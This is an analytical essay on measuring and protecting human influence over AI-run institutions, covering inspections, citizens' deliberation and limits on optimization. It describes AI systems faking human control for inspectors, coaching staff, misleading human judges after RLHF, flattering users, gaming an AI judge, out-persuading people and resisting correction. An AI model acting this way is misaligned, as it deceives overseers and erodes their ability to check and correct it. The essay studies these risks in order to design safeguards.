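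Shehata recommends using metrics alongside peer review and other evidence to prompt questions, not to make final judgments. Bevan and Hood similarly distinguish indicators that work like dials, which give a reliable reading, from those that work like tin openers, which only show where to investigate. Most of the proposed indicators of human influence are tin openers, so an inspector has to investigate what they flag.

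### Discretion after the fact

In *Strengthening and Streamlining Bank Capital Regulation*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2017) argue that banks will find a way around any capital rule set in advance, and that adding rules is a poor response. The largest US banks already had to meet at least ten separate capital requirements. The paper proposes leaving some matters open and letting regulators fill the gaps once they have seen how banks respond. Regulators could do this, for example, through the annual stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession.

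They would also merge the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio into a single risk-weighted requirement where possible. With separate rules, the same $100 of risky loans can require $5 of capital at a bank limited by a 5 per cent leverage rule and $12 at one limited by a 12 per cent risk-weighted rule, for no good reason. But merging the rules would remove the protection that one ratio offers when a bank games the other, so regulators would have to rely more on their discretion.

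The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 shows how supervisors' discretion can fail. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, found that supervisors had identified serious problems but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. A more revealing indicator might have changed little, because supervisors already knew enough to act.

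Unlike a rule that requires action at a set threshold, discretion lets an official keep waiting for more evidence. It also lets a regulator treat similar firms differently, which invites lobbying and complaints of unfairness. One compromise is to give inspectors discretion over what they investigate but set deadlines for responding to what they find. If a firm's staff fail an override trial, for example, the firm might have 30 days to pass another or lose permission to use AI for those decisions.

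### What a large capability gap would change

Random selection still works against a more capable optimizer, but it determines only which firms inspectors examine. The inspectors must also recognise deception when they see it. Suppose 30 of 100 randomly chosen firms fake human control. Inspectors who recognise the deception 80 per cent of the time will expose 24 of them. If better AI cuts that rate to 5 per cent, they will expose one or two, and the agency may conclude that the problem has almost disappeared.

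Inspectors' independence depends mainly on who appoints and pays them, so the Gujarat arrangements could work however capable the inspected firm's AI is. But inspectors may also become dependent on an AI developer if they need AI tools to read the firm's records and the same developer supplies the firm's systems. An AI system could also study an inspector's past reports to learn what the inspector usually accepts, though assigning inspectors at random and at short notice would make this less useful.

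Legal authority doesn't depend on intelligence either, but regulators are more willing to use it when there are alternatives to what they would shut down. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a textile plant because other plants would keep making cloth. If all of a country's payments ran through one AI system, the regulator might not dare to switch it off, whatever the inspectors found. The threat of a shutdown is therefore least credible where people have already lost the most influence, which is a reason to test it while alternatives still exist. The problem is harder still when the optimizer is the state that employs the inspectors.

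An auditor in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant, and inspectors of an AI system would have even less time relative to what they must check, because the system may make thousands of decisions a day. Unexpected questions would also be somewhat less useful. A manager who has falsified records may struggle to answer one, because the answer has to fit everything else on file. An AI system with access to all the files could produce a consistent answer, with supporting documents, in seconds.

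Inspectors can test whether a firm's staff really made a decision by questioning them without their AI assistants. People who made a decision can usually explain what would have changed their minds, while people who only approved it often can't. The AI system could coach staff beforehand, but if the inspector picks a few decisions at random from thousands, they would have to understand nearly all of them to be sure of passing. By then they would have much of the knowledge needed to make the decisions themselves. The interview is less useful if the system has persuaded staff that its choices are right, because they can then give its reasons fluently and sincerely as their own.

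## Can public deliberation be the final check when AI can persuade the public?

Public deliberation can be a useful final check if participants hear opposing sides, have time to verify what they hear and decide without relying on AI systems. But it can't be fully independent of an optimizer, which can target people's judgment just as it can target an indicator. In text conversations, chatbots already change political opinions more than expert human persuaders do, and people are poor at telling when a chatbot's claims are false. Much of this advantage seems to come from the speed and volume of chatbots' writing, which the organisers of a deliberation can limit.

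### What happens at a deliberation

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who meet over several weekends to study an issue and agree on a recommendation. One assembly in British Columbia had about 160 members.

A deliberative poll measures how opinions change and doesn't ask participants to agree. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the steps:

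1. Organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey it, as in an ordinary opinion poll.
2. An advisory committee whose members disagree about the issues checks the briefing materials for accuracy and balance.
3. Participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and discuss the arguments in small groups with moderators who hide their own views.
4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who disagree with each other.
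5. Participants privately fill in the first questionnaire again. Nobody asks them to vote in front of the others.

Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending.

The case for letting the public judge whether people still have enough influence is that the question is partly about values. A statistic might show that AI systems make 70 per cent of corporate decisions, but it can't show whether that is too many, because that depends on which decisions people want to keep. Somebody has to decide what level of each indicator counts as dangerous, and a deliberating group could do so after hearing the arguments. The group could also point out a loss of influence that no indicator measures.

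Ordinary polls are less suited to this. Fishkin and his co-authors note that one opinion among millions makes almost no difference, so few people have a reason to study a complicated issue. In a small group, each person's view matters more.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on decision-making algorithms. They discussed particular proposals, which is easier than judging how much influence people have over a whole society.

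### America in One Room

One of the best-measured deliberations took place in Dallas in September 2019. "America in One Room" brought together 526 registered voters, of whom 523 completed it, and a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table shows average ratings for four of them:

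| Proposal | Democrats, before | Democrats, after | Republicans, before | Republicans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying for legal status | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Keep protecting people who came to the US illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

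The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The control group's opinions hardly changed. The two parties moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarized proposals, though not on the Green New Deal. On average, participants moved left on immigration but right on the economy, which is some evidence that the organisers weren't simply steering them towards one party's views.

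Large changes of opinion don't show that people judged better, because skilful manipulation would also produce them. The Republicans' change on refugees equals 23 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average effect of a chatbot told to persuade people. If a weekend of deliberation can move people this far, whoever chooses the speakers and writes the briefings has a lot of power.

The changes also faded. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), participants' average position on immigration moved from 4.3 to 3.2 over the weekend and was back to 4.0 ten months later. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the lasting effects on policy views seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. They argue that this doesn't undermine a deliberation's recommendation, because its purpose is to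 show what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable, but an agency tracking human influence would then have to repeat the whole process with a new sample for each measurement.

### Judges who can be misled

The main objection to this proposal is that human judgment is also a measure an optimizer can target. An AI system that gains from people's approval may learn to win it without deserving it. Debate between AI systems has the same weakness, since a human judges the outcome.

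*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The researchers trained a small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice, using scores from a reward model that imitated human ratings. People had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them.

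People approved the model's answers more often after it was trained, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. The trained model had become better at inventing convincing evidence, including statistics. In a similar experiment with programs, the share of faulty programs that people accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

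Later work weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never received the stories. The language model received so little of each story during training that it couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent and the gaming disappeared.

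Chandna and his co-authors corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, the gaming didn't return, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, and say it has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often normal training produces misleading models, but better evidence about the judges, who accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound convincing. They had little chance to check those answers. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A deliberation can give people much more time than the judges had.

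Removing approval from training might not solve the problem either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how much three open language models flattered and agreed with users after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from general text and example answers, their flattery scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The models were small, and approval could still be an indirect cause if other chatbots wrote some of the example answers.

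### How well chatbots persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers then compared their average rating with a control group's.

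Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to use facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

The researchers also optimized directly for changing people's minds. They trained a reward model to predict how persuasive each reply would be, had a language model write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This best-of-n sampling, with human opinion as the target, raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. That was enough to match or beat a version of GPT-4o, so someone who wanted to sway an assembly wouldn't need the largest AI systems.

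Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. With the most persuasive combination of methods, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't increase its effect. It seems more likely that a model pushed to make many claims also makes more false ones.

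Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. The debaters included four world champions, and all the persuaders worked by text:

| Persuader | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
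| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems, in the first two experiments | 13.9 |

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held an AI system to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

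People could barely tell when a persuader was misleading them. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's feeling that it had lied or made things up was 0.05. In another experiment, AI raised more money for a charity than professional canvassers did, so its effect wasn't limited to survey answers.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but an assistant that people use every day can keep repeating its arguments. People outside a paid study may not want to discuss politics with a chatbot for long, though.

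### What a deliberation can do about it

In these experiments, each participant faced the persuader alone, and nobody argued the other side. A deliberation can bring participants together and include opposing arguments, and its organisers have several other defences.

Choosing members by lot makes them hard to target in advance. Suppose an AI conversation moves a person's opinion by 13 points on average. A campaign that reaches 1 per cent of the population moves the average opinion in a random sample by only 0.13 points. If the campaigners learn the members' names and reach them all, the average moves by 13 points. Organisers should therefore draw the sample late and keep the names private until the verdict.

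Choosing participants by lottery gives no protection against a widely used assistant that has already influenced nearly everyone, because a fair sample will share the public's distorted view. Hearing both sides may correct some of the distortion. Fishkin and his co-authors expected participants in Dallas to change their minds because many had formed their views without seriously considering the other party's arguments. AI persuasion might leave people in a similar position, but the 2019 event can't show whether a weekend of deliberation would undo years of AI persuasion.

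Organisers can also keep AI systems out of the room. A witness can still read a script that an AI system wrote, but the audience hears it at human speed, and equal speaking time limits how many claims each side can make. The results for the slowed-down AI system suggest that these limits would remove much of its advantage, although a speech differs from a text conversation. Members also need breaks between sessions and access to people who can check facts.

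Hearing both sides is a defence only if someone can argue that people have lost influence. If all the experts work for AI companies or rely on AI systems for their evidence, the opposing panel may not provide real opposition.

Members should also be able to change the agenda. In Dallas they chose what to ask the experts, but the organisers chose the 47 proposals and so could still control the agenda. An assembly on human influence could, for example, send an inspector to a firm that was not in its briefing and ask for an override trial there.

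### AI as a mediator

Keeping AI out of a deliberation entirely means giving up help that might improve it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, a system that reads participants' opinions on an issue, writes a statement the group might endorse, and revises it in response to their criticism.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, whereas simply sharing opinions did not reduce division. This is good evidence that AI can help people find common ground, which is slow work for human mediators in large groups.

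But Tessler and colleagues trained the AI mediator to maximize the group's approval ratings. A statement can win approval because it captures what people agree on or because it glosses over an important disagreement, and the ratings alone can't show which. This matters most when the question is whether AI has too much influence, because the mediator's developer has a stake in the answer. Members could guard against this by comparing the mediator's draft with one written by a person and publishing any objections alongside the final statement.

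Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a deliberation. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) adds that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. An assembly that can't examine an AI mediator is safer with a human mediator, even if the human's statements are less popular.

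### Would people notice that they had lost influence?

People sometimes notice a loss of influence, but often only afterwards. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others asked for word-for-word scripts over 50 to 100 exchanges and kept coming back for more. Sharma and colleagues warn that small distortions can add up, possibly without the person realising it.

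Losing influence over a whole society is harder to see. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not notice when a ministry stops needing their cooperation. Members of an assembly would have to rely on evidence from others, and if that evidence consists of the usual indicators, whatever distorted the indicators will mislead the assembly too. Members should also hear directly from people who have tried to overrule an AI system, and see the results of override trials.

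People may also give up influence willingly. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The sample wasn't nationally representative, but the figure shows that an assembly might knowingly approve a transfer of power to AI. That would be an exercise of human influence, but it could be the last one if nobody could reverse it. It is therefore better to ask an assembly "Could we take this decision back?" than "Do we have enough influence?", because the answer is easier to test and depends less on what people have grown used to.

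### Does the verdict bind anyone?

A deliberation's verdict is not normally binding. Fishkin and his co-authors describe it as a recommendation, and a government or company can ignore it. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab has brought companies including Microsoft and DoorDash into a 2026 forum on AI agents, but taking part does not commit them to follow its conclusions.

In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and China endorsed a similar principle in its account of talks with the United States. Neither statement settles who decides whether people are still in control. An assembly could fill that role only if governments agreed to act on its answer.

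Deliberation can have some influence through elections. A year after the Dallas weekend, participants' voting still differed from the control group's, even though their policy views had largely reverted. But 523 voters can't change a national result, so deliberation would matter only if far more people took part, and only while elections still determine what the state does.

A legislature could give the assembly's verdict legal force in advance. For example, permission to use AI for certain government decisions could expire every three years unless a newly drawn assembly renewed it, so officials could not keep the permission by ignoring the assembly. But this would also give people much more reason to manipulate the verdict, so the assembly's members would need stronger protection.

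## Can the pressure on indicators be limited instead?

A developer can limit how hard an AI system pursues a score, and even a crude score can then do some good. But nobody knows how to tell in advance how much pressure is safe. Competition between firms or states is much harder to limit, because nobody controls it and its effects build up over time.

### Staying close to a safe baseline

Marklund and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on how much information a safe proxy must contain, also proved a more hopeful result that they call Goldilocks' law. It concerns an agent with a safe baseline, which is the best it could do without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. The agent then learns about its environment and chooses how likely it is to take each possible course of action, so as to maximize

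λ × (expected proxy score under P) − KL(P, P₀)

The terms are as follows:

- P is the set of probabilities the agent chooses, and P₀ is the baseline set.
- λ (lambda) is the optimization pressure.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far P has moved from P₀. It is zero if the two are the same and grows as the agent favours actions that are rare under the baseline.

The solution multiplies each baseline probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results to add up to one. When λ is zero, the agent follows the baseline.

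Goldilocks' law holds that, however little information people can supply, some proxy containing no more than that will beat the baseline on average at some positive λ. The proof uses a proxy made of a weak signal of the true value plus random noise. Under light pressure, the agent shifts slightly towards options with higher scores. The noise favours neither better nor worse options, so on average the agent shifts towards better ones. The only other requirement is that the baseline options sometimes differ in true value.

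Suppose an AI system chooses how a firm makes decisions, and its score is a rating of human influence. Under the baseline it chooses almost evenly between a sound arrangement, with a score and true value of 1, and a poor one, with a score and true value of 0. One time in a thousand it chooses a loophole, which scores 3 but has a true value of −1:

| Pressure λ | Average score | Chance of the loophole (%) | Average true value |
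|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.1 | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 8.8 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 43 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 2.96 | 98 | −0.96 |

The best pressure here is about 1.5. If the loophole were a thousand times rarer, the best pressure would be about 4, and the average true value would reach 0.97. But a developer who wrongly assumed the loophole was that rare and set λ to 4 would get an average true value of −0.71. The safe pressure therefore depends on how common the loopholes are, which people usually don't know.

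The theorem gives no way to find the right λ. It also doesn't guarantee that a particular proxy will help at any λ, because a proxy whose errors favour bad options can do harm even under the lightest pressure. Developers still use similar limits, such as penalising a language model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself or stopping training early.

The penalty can fail completely if errors have a heavy tail. Suppose an error gives one arrangement in a trillion a score of a million. An AI system that picks this arrangement once in every 100,000 choices raises its average score by 10, but its KL divergence from the baseline is only about 0.00015. Everything else it does can stay the same, so people gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a strategy always exists when baseline scores have a heavy tail. When the tail is light, a small divergence allows only a small increase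 in the average score.

Their tests suggest that this isn't yet a problem for language models. They searched for text that would fool an open reward model. Using the best example 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

### Choosing from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit an optimizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer, which ranks ordinary actions by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10 per cent. The ordinary actions come from a chosen baseline, for example what a person in the same job might do.

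A 10 per cent quantilizer makes each action in the top tenth ten times as likely as it was under the baseline, and never takes the others. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, however misleading the score is, provided that no action has negative harm. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

Suppose one ordinary arrangement in 10,000 would permanently take control away from a firm's staff, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the dangerous arrangements have the highest scores:

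| Picks at random from | Average score | Chance of a dangerous arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary arrangements | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 10% | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 99.95 | 1 in 10 |
| Top 0.01% | 99.995 | certain |

The first step adds 45 points and the next only 4.5, but each multiplies the risk by ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the fraction to a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. An owner who saw only the scores would have a reason to keep lowering the fraction.

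A quantilizer is only as safe as the baseline it samples from. If 5 per cent of ordinary arrangements fake human control and all of them score in the top tenth, they make up half of that tenth. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. Staying near the reference behaviour limits how much selection multiplies bad outputs, but doesn't remove the ones a flawed filter has already let through.

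Gradual disempowerment also changes what is ordinary. If the baseline is whatever firms currently do, and firms hand over more decisions every year, a quantilizer will hand over more too. A developer could fix the baseline at an earlier year's practices, but as technology changed, fewer of them would still be usable.

Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. Suppose a harmful plan needs six steps, and an ordinary manager takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. A system that quantilizes each step separately might take each with a probability of 1 in 10, which makes the whole plan a million times more likely. Quantilizing over whole plans would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the developer would then need a baseline for whole plans.

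*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will rarely hand a task to a maximizer if doing so would be very unusual under the baseline. This protection disappears once firms routinely delegate to maximizers.

### A limit on principle

Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimization before it causes failures, because nobody can tell in advance how much is too much. With most products, a developer could increase optimization until results got worse and then reduce it. But a capable system may resist correction that would lower its score, so the first serious failure could be irreversible. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it can't improve beyond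 a certain point.

One objection is that this argument supports having a limit but doesn't show where to set it. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a given margin is wide enough, and Maier and his co-authors propose no figure. They could reply that a lower limit is usually safer than a higher one, even when nobody knows by how much. People would still have to decide how much benefit to give up for an unknown reduction in risk.

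A limit can also fail because it restricts the wrong thing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a working system in which a revised prompt used an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23 to 80 per cent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A cap on training or on the length of edits wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because one new line in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour.

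Another objection is that developers can sometimes find the point where more pressure starts to lower true quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-n sampling and similar methods in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They state that true quality changes direction at most once as pressure rises. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting.

The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose an answer is bad only if its score falls between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent. The chance that the highest-scoring answer is good is 89.9 per cent with one sample, 88.8 with two, 98.5 with ten and 36.8 with a thousand, so it falls, rises and then falls again. A developer who tested only up to ten samples would have no warning of the later fall.

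HedgeTune also needs true scores for a sample of answers. An agency could partly replace these with override trials. It would raise the stakes of an indicator slowly and stop if the trials showed that people were losing control. But *Embedded Agency* warns that an adversary has a reason to behave well until testing is over, and that some harmful strategies appear only when optimization is powerful enough to find them. Good results under low pressure are therefore weak evidence of how an indicator will perform when the pressure increases.

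A limit also gives up benefits without any gain when errors have thin enough tails for optimization to stay useful. Even where quality declines, it may decline slowly, as in the best-of-n experiments by Gao and his co-authors. The case for a limit on principle is therefore strongest where failure would be irreversible and nobody has a reliable second measure. Both conditions may well hold for human influence.

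### Low stakes and no action

An agency can't add a KL penalty to a firm's objectives, but it can decide how much depends on a score. The interest rates that German banks charged stayed informative about risk while regulators made no use of them. But a measure with no consequences gives nobody a reason to improve. Although England's star ratings led to gaming, they also seem to have shortened hospital waits.

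Frankel and Kartik's model shows how AI makes this trade-off worse. If AI makes the data four times easier to manipulate, the agency can keep scores as informative as before by cutting the reward for a good score to a quarter of its earlier level. But firms then have a quarter of their earlier incentive to keep people in charge, just as doing so becomes more expensive. Weak incentives, which are optimal in the multitask model when important work goes unmeasured, help only if firms would do some of that work anyway.

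One way to ease the trade-off is to give each firm little to gain from its own answer, while still basing important national decisions on the total. A statistical agency could collect firms' answers in confidence and publish only the national total, and the legislature could commit to act if that total fell below a set level. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, action would cost each of them $1 million, and a false answer from one firm reduces the chance of action by 1 in 10,000. That firm gains only $100 on average by lying.

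This works only if firms answer independently. If 3,000 of them use the same AI system to fill in their returns, a single bias in that system affects 30 per cent of the answers, even though no firm agreed to mislead anyone. It also doesn't work for a government that reports on itself, since its answer decides the result. The total doesn't show which firms are responsible, so inspectors would still have to find them.

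### Competition as an optimizer

The pressure on an indicator can grow as AI improves, even if an agency keeps its penalties constant. Suppose a good score allows a firm to use AI for major decisions, which saves it $1 million a year now and $50 million a year once AI has improved. The firm then has fifty times as much to gain from the same score under the same rule.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the competition pushing firms and states to replace people also reinforces itself. Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so fewer capable people are available to keep in charge later. Human labour comes with payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI, so a firm may save money by switching even if AI does the work no better.

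Competition can act as a strong optimizer even when each firm optimizes only weakly. Suppose each of the three arrangements from the first example starts with a market share equal to its baseline probability. Firms with the poor arrangement don't grow, those with the sound one grow at 10 per cent a year, and those with the loophole grow at 30 per cent, all compounded continuously. After t years, each arrangement's share is its original share multiplied by e^(growth rate × t), rescaled so that the shares add up to one.

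This is the formula for the AI system with the KL penalty, with λ equal to t/10, so the same table describes the market. Average true value peaks after about 15 years, returns to roughly its starting level after 25 and is close to its minimum after 50. No firm has to search for the loophole, because one in a thousand happened to start with it and competition then increased those firms' share of the market.

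A developer can keep λ at 1.5, but a market won't stop by itself after 15 years. To stop it there, a regulator would have to prevent the loophole firms from growing, even though they have the best scores. It could instead slow the process by reducing the advantage of replacing people, for example by taxing AI labour more like human labour. If that halved every growth rate, the peak would come after 30 years instead of 15. The agency would have twice as long to revise its indicators and inspect firms, unless improvements in AI widened the advantage again.

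The growth rates in this example are invented, and Kulveit and his co-authors argue from incentives rather than measurements of how quickly firms lose business when they keep people in charge. Some customers may prefer such firms. Courts and water utilities face little direct competition, so they could keep people in charge without losing business to a rival.

States have no regulator above them to slow their competition. If only one country taxes AI labour, it may lose industry or military strength to others, so it has a reason to wait for an agreement. But each party would need evidence that the others were keeping the agreement, and the stakes for any indicator used as evidence would be very high.
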